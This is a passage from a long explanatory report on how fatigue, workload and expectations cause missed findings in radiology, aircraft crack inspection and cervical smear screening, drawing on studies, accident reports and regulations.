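Findings on reading volume also conflict. Radiology Business reports that Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues found residents had nearly three times the odds of missing something on high-volume shifts. The odds were also higher at busy moments within a shift, which suggests that pace matters as well as total volume. A study of brain and spine scans, described in AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, linked errors to busier shifts and to longer reading times. Hurrying can't explain the link with longer reading times, which probably arises because difficult scans take longer to read and produce more errors.

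By contrast, *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* reports no reliable link between shift and accuracy among radiographers giving a first opinion on X-rays, even though average workload rose by almost half from one shift to the next. Accuracy in individual hours ranged from 79% to 94%, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

In the hospital study *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior colleagues corrected slightly fewer of the juniors' reports from the night than from the day, although the difference was not statistically significant. The juniors read about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day. They also had 24 hours off before a night shift and 48 hours off afterwards, and could not work more than 12 hours in a row. The lighter work and protected rest may have offset the effect of working at night,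 but the study had no comparison group without these conditions.

### Why a batch and a shift differ

The simplest difference is length. The trial's batches lasted about half an hour, and the longest sessions in the later analysis usually lasted a few hours, whereas the residents' errors increased only after ten hours. We can therefore infer little about the tenth hour of work from evidence that someone can read 200 mammograms without a break, especially since they may have read many earlier batches by then.

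The two kinds of study also seem to capture different changes. During a batch, readers mostly become stricter. This shift can begin within minutes, and a break partly reverses it. After a full day, the radiologists in Krupinski's experiment were less able to tell fractures from normal bone. Eye strain and mental fatigue could both contribute to this, and neither necessarily disappears after a 20-minute break. Sleep loss adds to both on night shifts.

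Control over the work may also matter. Mammogram readers can look at an image for as long as they need and pause when they like, and any cancer stays in view, unlike the brief signals in Mackworth's test. They also do one kind of task, often with few interruptions. Emergency radiologists have less control over when cases arrive, and their work mixes different scans and levels of urgency. When the queue grows, they may have to choose between delaying a patient's treatment and spending less time on each image.

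Studies of batches make fairer comparisons than studies of shifts. A woman's place in a batch has little to do with her risk of cancer, and the English trial reversed the order to check this. The hour of a hospital shift, however, is linked to the time of night, the number of patients waiting and how ill they are. The evidence for a decline late in a shift is therefore weaker than the evidence that radiologists apply a stricter criterion as they go through a batch.

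Making mammogram readers take a break every half hour would probably increase recalls and find few extra cancers, if any. Shortening a 12-hour night shift, however, might prevent some serious errors, provided that the colleague who takes over is rested and has time to read the remaining examinations.

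## Misses after a first finding in medical images

When a chest X-ray shows both a nodule (a small round growth in the lung) and a broken rib, a radiologist may report the nodule but miss the rib, even if they would have noticed the rib on its own. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. The name reflects W. J. Tuddenham's proposal in 1962 that radiologists feel satisfied once they have found something and stop looking.

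Misses after a first finding happen within a single image, so they can occur in the first image of the day. The review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that they account for up to a third of some kinds of reading error. A hospital that checks only whether radiologists flagged the right images will overlook these misses, because it counts an image as a success even if the radiologist found one abnormality and missed another.

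### Adding a nodule to the same image

*Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990) found that radiologists were reliably less accurate at detecting a real abnormality in an X-ray when a simulated nodule was added elsewhere in the image. Radiologists read each image with and without the nodule, and the researchers scored only their responses to the real abnormality. Because the real abnormality was identical in both versions, the nodule must have caused the difference. This ruled out the possibility that abnormalities are harder to see in patients who have two simply because their images are more confusing.

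### Whether readers stop early

The original explanation for these misses was that readers stop looking once they have found something. If so, they should finish sooner when an image contains two abnormalities, because they will find one of them sooner. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991), in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, tested this by timing ten observers. A typical inspection lasted 46 seconds. On average, observers found simulated nodules after 18 seconds and real abnormalities after 25, and they spent the same total time on images with no abnormality, one or two. Wolfe and others have concluded that the original explanation was wrong.

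Total time is a poor test, though, because it includes the time spent examining and reporting the nodule. A radiologist who spends eight of the 46 seconds on the nodule has only 38 left for everything else. Something similar seems to happen with chest CT scans, which radiologists view as a stack of cross-sections, or slices. Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2012), in *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, again added nodules to real scans. Readers spent nine seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest, so the total barely changed. Most of these readers were still in training, so more experienced radiologists may behave differently.

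Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues measured search time separately from reporting time in *Satisfaction of search* (2026). They asked 60 people without medical training to find semi-transparent faces, some obvious and some faint, in photographs of forests, at an average of no more than 30 seconds per scene. People found 58% of the faint faces when these were alone, but 48% when the same scene also contained an obvious face. When they missed a faint face, they had searched for an average of 12.8 seconds before giving up if they had found an obvious one, and 16.5 seconds if the faint face was the only one. Eighteen radiologists did the same task and found 69% of the faint faces that were alone and 50% of those alongside an obvious one.

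People who kept searching longer after finding an obvious face tended to miss fewer faint ones, but the correlation was modest (−0.32). Stopping early is therefore probably one of several causes of these misses.

The experiment also gave people some reason to stop searching once they had found an obvious face. Half of the scenes without an obvious face contained a faint one, but only a third of the scenes with an obvious face did. Nobody told the participants this, but they could have learned it during the experiment. Expectations seem to matter, because Stothart and Brockmole found in 2019 that people who expected a second target searched longer after finding the first. In an accident victim, one fracture may make another more likely, so a radiologist who finds one would have less reason to stop searching.

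### A bias in the measurement

Many laboratory studies exaggerated how often finding one target makes people miss another. Researchers often counted only the images in which people found the obvious target first. This excludes images in which the faint target was easy enough to find first, so the remaining faint targets are harder than average. People will find a smaller share of them even if finding the obvious target doesn't affect their search.

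Mark Becker and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020. In the version that Hollingworth and colleagues used, the hit rate to expect if the first find has no effect is

expected hit rate = (h × q) / (h × q + 1 − h)

Here, h is the hit rate for faint targets that appear alone (58% in the forest experiment), and q is the share of double finds in which people found the obvious target first (about 88%). These values give an expected hit rate of about 55%. People actually found 46% of the faint faces after an obvious one, so the first find lowered the hit rate by nine percentage points rather than 12. According to Adamo and colleagues, the correction also shrank the effect in an earlier experiment with letters from 1.63 standard deviations to 0.95.

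Berbaum's method avoids this bias because it counts every image, whichever abnormality the reader found first. But it can't show whether the misses happened because the reader found the nodule or just because the nodule was there.

### Looking without recognising

Researchers use eye tracking to divide misses into three kinds. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land on the abnormality. In a recognition error, they land on it for less than about half a second, and the reader does not notice it. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for longer but does not report it. Stopping the search early would mostly produce search errors.

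Search errors, in which the radiologist never looks at the abnormality, cause a small share of the misses after a first finding in X-rays. In *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search* (1995), Samuel and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes as they read chest X-rays. Adamo and colleagues report that the radiologists in that study had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, and that recognition errors rose by 20% when an image had more than one abnormality. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998), Berbaum's team recorded the gaze of 20 radiologists. The radiologists reported fewer of the real abnormalities when a nodule was present, even though they looked at those abnormalities for about as long as they did without the nodule.

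People make more search errors with other kinds of image. When they look for letters on a screen, they never look at about half of the letters they miss after finding the first. Drew, Vo and colleagues (2011), in *Searching in Three Dimensions*, found that radiologists reading chest CT scans often missed a lesion because they never looked at it. They suggest that someone who pauses on a slice may overestimate how much of it they have searched. Early stopping may therefore matter more in a large stack of images than in a single X-ray.

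The boundary between recognition and decision errors is less certain. Some researchers set it at half a second of looking and others at about one second, so a fracture that a reader looks at for 0.7 seconds and misses would be classified differently depending on the study. Some abnormalities also take longer to recognise than others.

In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues had 20 observers describe aloud what they were looking at in 58 chest X-rays, to show whether they consciously considered an abnormality before rejecting it. The observers did this less often than their gaze times suggested, so most of the misses were probably failures of recognition. Describing the search aloud also reduced the satisfaction of search effect, perhaps because it made people search more deliberately.

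### Similar targets and limited memory

One explanation for the recognition errors is that the first find prepares people to see similar targets. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 types of target, Biggs and colleagues found that people missed fewer second targets when these shared the first target's colour or category, such as a gun and bullets. They missed fewest when the two were identical. Even then some of the effect remained, so a bias towards similar targets can't fully explain it.

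Being told what to look for can have a similar effect before anyone has found anything. Wolfe's laboratory asked 24 radiologists to search a chest CT scan for lung nodules, which are small, round and white. Only four reported the picture of a large black gorilla that the laboratory had placed in the scan.

Another explanation is that the first find takes up attention and working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Cain and Mitroff tested this in 2013 and found that people missed fewer second targets when the first target was removed as soon as they had found it. In a related experiment, the search ended after the first find and the same display returned later without that target. People then found the remaining target as often as they found targets that had been alone from the start. Clutter around a target made it harder to find, but only if people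 had already found another one.

People often miss a second target that they look at between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the first, an effect psychologists call the attentional blink. It accounts for some misses in letter searches, but probably few in X-rays. In Berbaum's timing study, observers found the nodule and the real abnormality about seven seconds apart on average, far longer than the attentional blink lasts.

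Adamo and colleagues try to combine these explanations. They propose that people keep the first target in working memory as a template for what to look for next. The template draws attention to similar objects and leaves less capacity for recognising different ones. It fades with time, which would explain why people who continue searching miss fewer second targets. Adamo and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is largely untested. Because it emphasises memory, it also gives only a small role to the early stopping that Hollingworth and colleagues later found.

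### A stricter criterion

In more recent studies of chest X-rays, finding one abnormality changed radiologists' willingness to report others rather than their ability to detect them. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, repeated the original experiment with digital images. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. Half of the images contained another abnormality, such as a broken rib, pneumonia or gallstones. The nodule did not reduce accuracy, but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report anything else.

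Berbaum and colleagues also re-analysed their older film-based experiments. *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, by Krupinski, Berbaum and Schartz, describes 20 radiologists doing the same task near or at the end of a working day. The table compares the results. Radiologists rated their confidence in each report, and each figure is the midpoint between the result for only their most confident reports and the result for all of them.

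| Experiment | Hit rate without nodule | Hit rate with nodule | False alarm rate without nodule | False alarm rate with nodule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, 1990 and 2000 | 52% | 45% | 18.5% | 15% |
| Digital, 2015 | 35% | 29% | 11.5% | 7.5% |
| Digital, end of the working day | 39% | 33% | 10% | 5% |

Hits and false alarms fell together in all three rows, as they do when people adopt a stricter criterion. In the film studies, accuracy fell as well. Berbaum and colleagues don't know why the loss of accuracy disappeared, but suggest that changes in how radiologists train and work may be responsible.

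### Fatigue and rest

The nodule lowered the hit rate of radiologists at the end of their working day by about six percentage points, almost the same as in 2015. Krupinski and colleagues conclude that fatigue may add to the misses without changing the effect of the nodule. Their conference paper, *Does fatigue have any impact on satisfaction of search?*, describes a second experiment, with fractures. The criterion shifted in the same way, but tired radiologists spent less time on the images. In *Effect of fatigue on reading computed tomography examination*, Krupinski, Schartz and colleagues studied CT scans of patients with several injuries. Fatigue and multiple abnormalities again affected detection independently, but their effects on search time depended on each other. These studies had so few readers that they could have missed a small increase in the effect with fatigue.

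Rest alone is unlikely to prevent misses after a first finding. A break may help a tired radiologist find more abnormalities in general, but the next image with two abnormalities poses the same problem, and finding the first and missing the second takes less than a minute. Some people may be more vulnerable than others. Adamo's earlier experiments found that people who did worse on a vigilance task also missed more second targets, but this difference between people doesn't show that the effect grows as a session goes on.

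### Checklists and other remedies

Tuddenham suggested that radiologists should search systematically, for instance from left to right, rather than let their eyes wander. Berbaum's team later tested checklists, including one that radiologists read aloud. Adamo and colleagues appear to report that the checklists did not reduce these misses. They wrote that the checklists "did affect" the error rates, but they contrast this result with more successful uses of checklists, which makes sense only if they left out a "not".

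A checklist can make a radiologist look at the ribs, but that may not help much if the radiologist already looks at the broken rib but doesn't recognise the fracture. Checklists might help more with CT scans, where more of the misses are search errors. Structured reporting, in which radiologists fill in a fixed set of headings, works in a similar way. Adamo and colleagues mention no test of it in their review of remedies, so its value against this kind of miss is uncertain.

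Technical aids that draw attention to one abnormality have done little to help radiologists find others. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum and Caldwell gave radiologists computer prompts that always pointed correctly to the nodule. The satisfaction-of-search effect was about as large as without prompts, and the radiologists may have become even more reluctant to report other abnormalities. In abdominal X-rays, contrast dye that makes some organs stand out increased misses elsewhere in the image.

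Showing people where they have already looked did not reliably help them find single rare targets, and it can make search performance worse. In one experiment in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, greying out each part of a crowded scene after people had looked at it lowered the hit rate from 66% to 53%, perhaps because it discouraged them from looking again.

Hiding the first finding is more promising, given Cain and Mitroff's results. A workstation could cover each abnormality that a radiologist has marked and show the image again later. Adamo and colleagues recommend research on covering marked areas. The extra work would be small in a screening programme that flags 4% of images, since only those would need another look, but it could nearly double the number of images to read in a hospital where most patients have something wrong.

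## Missed cracks in aircraft and the accuracy of industrial inspection

Airlines rely on inspectors to find cracks before they become dangerous. More than 80% of inspections on large airliners are visual. Most of these cracks grow slowly over thousands of flights, so inspectors often get several chances to find the same one. The watchers in Mackworth's test had only one chance to notice each double jump. Even so, cracks went undetected through more than one inspection before two accidents in the late 1980s.

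### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 18 feet of its upper cabin at 24,000 feet on the way to Honolulu. The decompression swept a flight attendant overboard, but the pilots landed safely on Maui. Small fatigue cracks had linked up along a lap joint, a riveted seam where two sheets of the aircraft's skin overlap.

Five months earlier, two inspectors had independently examined some of the aircraft's lap joints, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered. They found cracks in one joint, and Aloha repaired it in two places. After the accident, investigators recovered part of this joint and found more cracks between the two repairs. Some were visible to the naked eye. Many others were large enough to detect with eddy-current equipment, which finds cracks by how they disturb small electric currents in the metal. Aloha's staff said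 they had tested the rest of the panel with this equipment, but the maintenance records didn't mention the test.

The joint that failed was a different one, on the left side of the aircraft, so finding every crack in the joints covered by the FAA's order would not have revealed the ones that opened the cabin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, criticised the FAA in *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* for not requiring inspection of all the joints that Boeing had proposed. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a passenger noticed a crack in the joint that later failed as she was boarding, but she didn't tell the crew.

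The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) describes the working conditions at Aloha. The order required inspectors to look closely at about 1,300 rivets. They stood on scaffolding or on top of the aircraft with a bright light, sometimes roped to the hangar rafters. Aloha needed all its aircraft every day, so the inspectors worked mostly at night and had only a few hours. The inspector who found the cracks and the colleague who trained him on the job had each received two hours of formal training in crack detection.

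The NTSB considered several reasons why both inspectors might have missed a detectable crack, including boredom, the length of the task, isolation and the effects of night work. It also suggested that people who check rivet after rivet without finding a crack begin to expect none. But it offered these only as possibilities and gave no evidence that either inspector's attention had faded. It concluded more firmly that Aloha's management had failed to give its maintenance staff enough guidance and support. One board member disagreed with blaming Aloha because he thought the whole airline system had been slow to deal with ageing aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*.

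### United Airlines flight 232

United Airlines flight 232 crashed because of a crack in a part that had passed six inspections. On 19 July 1989, the fan disk, the titanium wheel that holds the fan blades, broke apart in the DC-10's tail engine during flight. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, and the crew could barely steer. The aircraft crashed while landing at Sioux City, Iowa, and 112 of the 296 people on board died.

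The NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) traces the crack to a brittle flaw that formed in the metal during manufacture. Inspectors had checked the disk each time with fluorescent penetrant, a dyed oil that seeps into surface cracks. They clean off the excess oil, apply a powder that draws the dye back out, and look for glowing marks under ultraviolet light.

At the last inspection, in early 1988, the crack was almost half an inch long on the surface of the bore, the hole through the centre of the disk. General Electric, the engine's manufacturer, calculated this length from the way such cracks grow, and it matched the length of a discoloured area on the broken surface. Investigators also found traces of penetrant fluid inside the crack. United argued that an earlier treatment to strengthen the surface might have squeezed the crack shut, but the NTSB disagreed and concluded that a proper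 inspection would very probably have found it. General Electric's calculations suggested that several earlier inspections should have found it too, although the unusual metal around the flaw may have made it harder to detect.

The NTSB could not establish why the last inspector missed the crack. He may not have prepared the disk properly, or may not have turned it to see the area hidden by the cable it hung from. Loose powder from the cable may have covered the crack. He may also have looked only briefly at the bore, because inspectors often saw glowing marks around the rim of these disks but very rarely in the bore. The NTSB did not suggest that his attention had faded over the session.

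A brief look at the bore would fit the evidence that people miss rare kinds of target even when other kinds are common. A supervisor who counted all the marks that inspectors reported would not have noticed the problem, because they reported plenty on the rim.

The NTSB found that United's inspection procedures took too little account of human limitations. Inspectors worked alone with little supervision, and the process had few safeguards against their errors. The NTSB recommended more automation and a "second set of eyes" for critical parts.

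An engine on a Delta MD-88 broke apart during take-off in 1996. The NTSB concluded that Delta's penetrant inspection had missed a detectable crack (Flight Safety Foundation, 1998). Investigators again discussed inspectors' low expectations of finding a crack, and this time they also considered vigilance. The analysis in the NTSB's *Uncontained Engine Failure, Delta Air Lines Flight 1288* (1998) includes a section headed "Low Expectation of Finding a Crack and Decreased Vigilance".

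### Twelve inspectors and a retired airliner

Accident investigations cover only the missed cracks that led to accidents, so they can't show how often inspectors miss cracks. Floyd Spencer of Sandia National Laboratories led an experiment to measure that rate, with Donald Schurman, Colin Drury and others. The FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes how 12 working inspectors from four airlines each spent two days on ten tasks. Nine tasks were on a retired Boeing 737, and the tenth was on metal panels that imitated its lap joints and contained cracks of known length. The inspectors used job cards like those at their airlines and worked at their normal pace.

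The table shows results for the panels, the tie-clips (small brackets inside the cabin roof) and 64 other flaws on the aircraft, almost all of them cracks. The averages come from the published counts.

| Task | Average hit rate | Range between inspectors | Average false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 cracks in the panels | 46% | 19% to 66% | 3% |
| 24 cracked tie-clips out of 98 | 70% | 50% to 88% | 4% |
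| 64 other flaws on the aircraft | 41% | 16% to 53% | Not measured |

The 41% figure is probably too high, since most of the 64 flaws were listed only because at least one inspector had found them. The hit rate for the panels is slightly too low, because one inspector marked cracked rivets without saying how many cracks each had. These rates don't mean that airliners are unsafe, because many of the cracks were smaller than those airlines count on finding. A false alarm usually meant only that the inspector wanted an eddy-current test.

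The inspector who found the most cracks in the panels found the fewest flaws on the aircraft, while the one who found the fewest cracks did as well on the aircraft as anyone. A single test is therefore a poor way to choose inspectors, at least for work this varied.

False alarms also varied widely. The table shows d′ and c for three inspectors, calculated from their results on the panels. The values are approximate because hits are counted per crack and false alarms per rivet.

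| Inspector | Cracks found, of 117 | False alarms, of 382 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 2 | 22 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| No. 6 | 73 | 40 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| No. 7 | 69 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Inspector 6 found more than three times as many cracks as inspector 2, but they had almost the same sensitivity. The difference was that inspector 2 was much stricter about what to report. Spencer's team reached a similar conclusion from video recordings, which showed inspector 2 pausing over many of the cracks and then moving on. The team suggests that the cracks in the panels did not look as he expected, since he found nearly all the obvious flaws on the aircraft.

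The other inspectors had more trouble noticing cracks than judging them. In the recordings, inspectors paused at only 44% to 69% of the visible cracks in the panels, but most inspectors correctly reported most of the cracks they paused at. The team classified the cracks where inspectors didn't pause as search failures, though without eye tracking it couldn't tell search errors from recognition errors.

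### Time and experience

The fastest inspector finished all ten tasks in seven and a half hours, while the slowest would have needed almost 14. Inspectors who were slower across all the tasks found more of the cracked tie-clips (rank correlation 0.77). Time spent on the tie-clip task itself had a weaker correlation with finding them (0.44, not statistically significant), and time did not predict performance on the panels. The three inspectors who found the most cracked tie-clips had also inspected Boeing 737s most recently, so familiarity with the aircraft may explain part of their success.

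The experiment does not show whether detection declined during a shift. Each inspector did the tasks in a different order, which would make it possible to check for a decline, but the FAA report analyses order only for its effect on how long each task took.

Aviation experience was associated with better results on the aircraft, but inspection training seems to add little on a simple search task. In a second experiment, 12 inspectors and 12 mechanics or other maintenance staff looked for cracks in some of the same panels. The inspectors found 53% of the cracked rivets and the other staff found 44%, with false alarm rates of 11% and 9%. A flashlight with a more even beam made no reliable difference.

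The FAA report also reviews research on factory inspection. It says a 1973 study by Drury and Addison found that people detect more faults when they expect faults to be more common. According to the report, a study by Drury also found that inspectors with less time rejected more faulty items and more good ones. The report may have misstated this result, because it also notes that people find fewer targets when they must search a larger area in the same time.

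A later study by Wenner and Spencer, *The impact of instructions on aircraft visual inspection performance*, also found large differences between inspectors in the time they took and the number of flaws they detected. The 42 inspectors examined six areas of a Boeing 737.

### Probability of detection by crack length

A hit rate of 46% means little without knowing how long the cracks were. Engineers therefore use a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the chance of finding a crack of each length. One common form is

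probability of detection = Φ[(ln a − ln a₅₀) / s]

where a is the length of the crack and a₅₀ is the length that the inspector finds half the time. The value of s describes how gradually the chance of detection rises with length. A perfect curve would jump from 0% to 100% at a single length.

On the panels, inspector 7 found half the cracks at a length of 0.11 inches and 90% at 0.18 inches. Inspector 2 reached the same rates at 0.30 and 0.91 inches. By the formula above, inspector 2 would have only a 28% chance of finding a 0.18-inch crack. The other ten inspectors reached 90% at lengths between 0.16 and 0.36 inches. A typical eddy-current inspection of the same panels reached 90% at about 0.10 inches.

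Airlines and manufacturers combine probability-of-detection curves with estimates of how fast cracks grow to decide how often to inspect. A curve is useful for this only when applied to the task that produced it. When Spencer's team pooled the inspectors' results on the panels, a₅₀, the crack length detected half the time, was 0.13 inches (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.14). For 49 of the less obvious cracks on the aircraft, it was 4.5 inches (2 to 72). Length alone is a poor predictor of whether an inspector will find a crack that is behind a fitting or in a cluttered frame.

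Maintenance records can't easily replace such experiments, because they show only the cracks that inspectors found. Endoh and colleagues collected three years of these records from Japanese airlines and reported that the cracks found on dirty surfaces were longer than those found on clean ones. Dirt may well hide short cracks, but inspectors may also check dirty areas less often, which would give cracks there more time to grow.

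### What inspectors expect

Expectations influenced where the inspectors found cracks on the retired aircraft. Nine of the 12 found two cracks only 0.3 inches long, and most of those nine said the area was a known trouble spot. Some had predicted cracks there before looking.

Expecting a crack in one place can distract from others nearby. One inspector was so intent on finding a crack he expected from experience that he fetched a magnifying glass, but he missed a clearly visible 1.5-inch crack three inches away. All 12 inspectors reported a frame that had broken in two, but only three reported another visible crack about five inches above the break. This resembles the satisfaction of search seen in radiologists, though some inspectors may have deliberately stopped looking, since one remarked that the whole frame would need repair anyway.

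Instructions don't reliably create the right expectations either. A job card showed the exact location of a crack in a bulkhead, but only five of the 12 inspectors found it. One of them said the diagram had made him look harder. Others read their cards briefly and put them aside. Some of the diagrams also showed parts from angles that nobody could see on the assembled aircraft.

### The arithmetic of repeated inspection

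If each inspection has a 70% chance of finding a crack, it has a 30% chance of missing it. Three independent inspections would then all miss the crack with a probability of

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

Inspections are independent only if one inspector's miss doesn't change the chance that the next will miss the same crack. In practice, as with double reading, it usually does. Suppose half the cracks are easy to find and half are hard, and each inspector finds 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. The average detection rate is still 70%, but all three inspectors miss the same 8.3% of cracks, nearly all of them hard ones.

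Inspectors who share expectations about where cracks occur can all miss the same ones. Suppose that 10% of cracks are in places where no inspector looks closely, and that each inspector finds 78% of the rest. Each inspector then finds about 70% of all cracks, but repeated inspections cannot reduce the share missed below 10%.

| Number of inspections | Cracks missed if independent | Half easy, half hard | 10% in a shared blind spot |
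|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 15% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 8.3% | 11% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 1.4% | 10% |

Inspectors also tended to miss the same flaws on the retired aircraft. All 12 inspectors examined the areas containing 45 of the 64 flaws, and each inspector found 45% of these on average. If their misses had been independent, any three inspectors would all have missed about 17% of these flaws. The published results give an average of 26% across every possible group of three. The true figure is probably higher, because the list of flaws leaves out cracks that nobody found.

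At the rate in the last line of the table, six independent inspections would all miss a crack about once in 1,400 times. The fan disk on flight 232 passed six inspections, but this may have been more likely than that figure suggests, because the crack was smaller at the earlier inspections and the inspectors may all have expected to find nothing in the bore. A second inspector helps less if both share that expectation, or if the second relaxes because a colleague has already passed the part.

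Extra inspections are more useful when they fail for different reasons. An eddy-current test can find cracks too small to see, and an instruction to turn the disk and examine the whole bore directs the inspector to a specific area that could otherwise be missed. Asking a third person to repeat the same visual check under the same conditions will usually add less than the 2.7% figure suggests.

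## Cervical smear reading and its legal daily limit

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix on a glass slide. Specialists called cytotechnologists search the slide under a microscope for abnormal cells, which can develop into cancer if untreated. A slide holds many thousands of cells, and a few abnormal ones may be anywhere among them. The cytotechnologist must find the suspicious cells and judge them correctly. According to CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, pathologists never see most smears, so usually nobody checks a cytotechnologist's negative result.

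American law limits how many slides one person may examine in a day. It limits the amount of work and the hours together, so it also restricts time pressure, unlike the European baggage rule, which limits only minutes.

### The scandal behind the law

In November 1987, the Wall Street Journal reported that cut-rate laboratories gave screeners an incentive to rush. According to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists, the article found that about one in four cancers went undetected. Some laboratories charged as little as $1 per smear to attract other business from doctors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*. The pathologist Ann Moriarty recalls in Paxton's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (2010) that some laboratories also paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

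About 7,000 American women died of cervical cancer each year. Many had not had regular tests, but Dorothy Rosenthal, head of cytology at UCLA Medical Center, told the Los Angeles Times that she had "a cupboard full of cases" of women who went for smear after smear and still died. Such deaths don't prove that a screener misread a slide, since the sample may have contained no abnormal cells.

Problems in cytology testing prompted Congress to pass the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, according to *Questions and Answers* from CMS, the federal agency that enforces the law. When California considered its own legislation that year, the state's medical association objected that supporters had shown no "major evidence" of a widespread problem there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*. Between 1992 and 1994, regulators closed ten cytology laboratories as threats to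 public health. The CDC puts that at less than 1% of the total. The worst laboratories may have been rare, or inspectors may have caught only the most extreme cases.

### What the regulation requires

The regulation, in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory where that person works. They must spread the 100 slides over at least eight hours. Anyone who screens for less than eight hours has a proportionally lower limit:

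maximum number of slides = 100 × hours spent examining slides / 8

Someone who screens for four hours may examine up to 50 slides. The maximum pace is 12.5 slides an hour, or 4.8 minutes per slide. The regulation requires no breaks, so it doesn't limit time on task.

The limit of 100 slides is an "absolute maximum", and laboratories must not use it as a target. The technical supervisor, who is the pathologist in charge, must set a personal limit for each screener based on their accuracy and reassess it at least every six months. In practice, the maximum seems to have become the default. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that 95% to 99% of screeners had a personal limit of 100.

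To measure accuracy, a supervisor or another experienced person must re-examine at least 10% of the cases each screener calls negative, before the laboratory reports those results. The selection must be random but include some cases from women with an above-average risk of cervical cancer.

This check finds too few misses to measure one person's hit rate well. Suppose a screener examines 100 slides a day, of which five are abnormal, and misses one of the five. A random 10% sample would include one missed slide every ten days. If the second person recognises 30% of these, a published estimate for re-examination, the check would find about four misses in six months. A screener who missed twice as many would have seven or eight, a difference that chance could easily hide.

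### The evidence for 100 slides

Moriarty, who chaired the College's cytopathology committee, told Paxton that the original numbers were "decided upon without any scientific backing". The government later explained one assumption behind them in the Federal Register's *CLIA Program; Cytology Proficiency Testing* (1995), which states that the rate of 12.5 slides an hour assumes that 5% of slides are abnormal.

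The law required the government to test screeners under normal working conditions as far as practicable, but the official test allowed two hours for ten slides. In a lawsuit, two consumer groups argued that this was too slow to be normal, and a court agreed. The government replied that up to 80% of the test slides were abnormal, and that abnormal slides take longer to judge.

If so, a safe daily number should depend on how many slides are abnormal, but the legal maximum is the same for every laboratory. The government put the abnormal share at 5% to 25% in ordinary laboratories. Taken literally, the government's two reading rates imply about 4.3 minutes for a normal slide and 14 minutes for an abnormal one. A laboratory with 20% abnormal slides would then average 6.2 minutes per slide, or 77 slides in eight hours. These figures probably exaggerate the difference between normal and abnormal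 slides, because the test also allowed time for unfamiliar stains and forms.

The government also rejected hiding test slides in routine work, because screeners would recognise them at once. Without such slides, a laboratory cannot directly measure what share of abnormal slides its screeners catch. Andrew Renshaw and Tarik Elsheikh, two pathologists who have studied workload, have since proposed inserting known abnormal slides, according to CAP Today's *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy*.

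Other authorities set different limits. California's limit is 80 slides a day, and the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, has proposed the same limit for cervical smears. PathologyOutlines, an online reference, lists daily limits of 80 in Canada, 70 in Australia, 32 in the United Kingdom and 25 to 50 in Italy. Some of this variation may come from differences in working hours and in how each country counts slides.

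### Fields chosen by a machine

In 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and selects 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the screener to examine. If all 22 look normal, the screener can report the smear as negative without searching the rest. Otherwise, the screener must examine the whole slide. A competing system, FocalPoint, selects ten fields.

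The machine does much of the searching, but the screener must still recognise what is in the fields. In most of the misses in a trial by Roberts and colleagues, at least one of the 22 fields contained abnormal changes. Automation bias might contribute to such misses, but the trial did not test for it.

The FDA set the maximum at 200 slides a day for ThinPrep and 170 for FocalPoint. According to *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* (Elsheikh, 2012), both figures relied on manufacturers' trials in which hardly anyone screened for a full day. The fastest ThinPrep screener read about 120 slides in 4.2 hours a day, which the manufacturer scaled up to 230 for an eight-hour day. At a laboratory where people screened for 7.8 hours a day, the average was 109 slides.

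A pace of 200 slides in eight hours leaves 144 seconds per slide. Elsheikh estimates that handling the slide and using the computer take 91 of those seconds, so the screener has 53 seconds for the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

Laboratories counted these slides in different ways until 2010, when the FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* gave a standard method. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected fields, and as one and a half if the screener then examines all of it. The total must not exceed 100:

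counted slides = slides examined × (0.5 + share examined in full)

One person may handle 143 slides a day if 20% of them get a full examination, or 167 if only 10% do. The method therefore sets a higher limit for a screener who overlooks the signs that should lead to a full examination.

### What happened when screeners sped up

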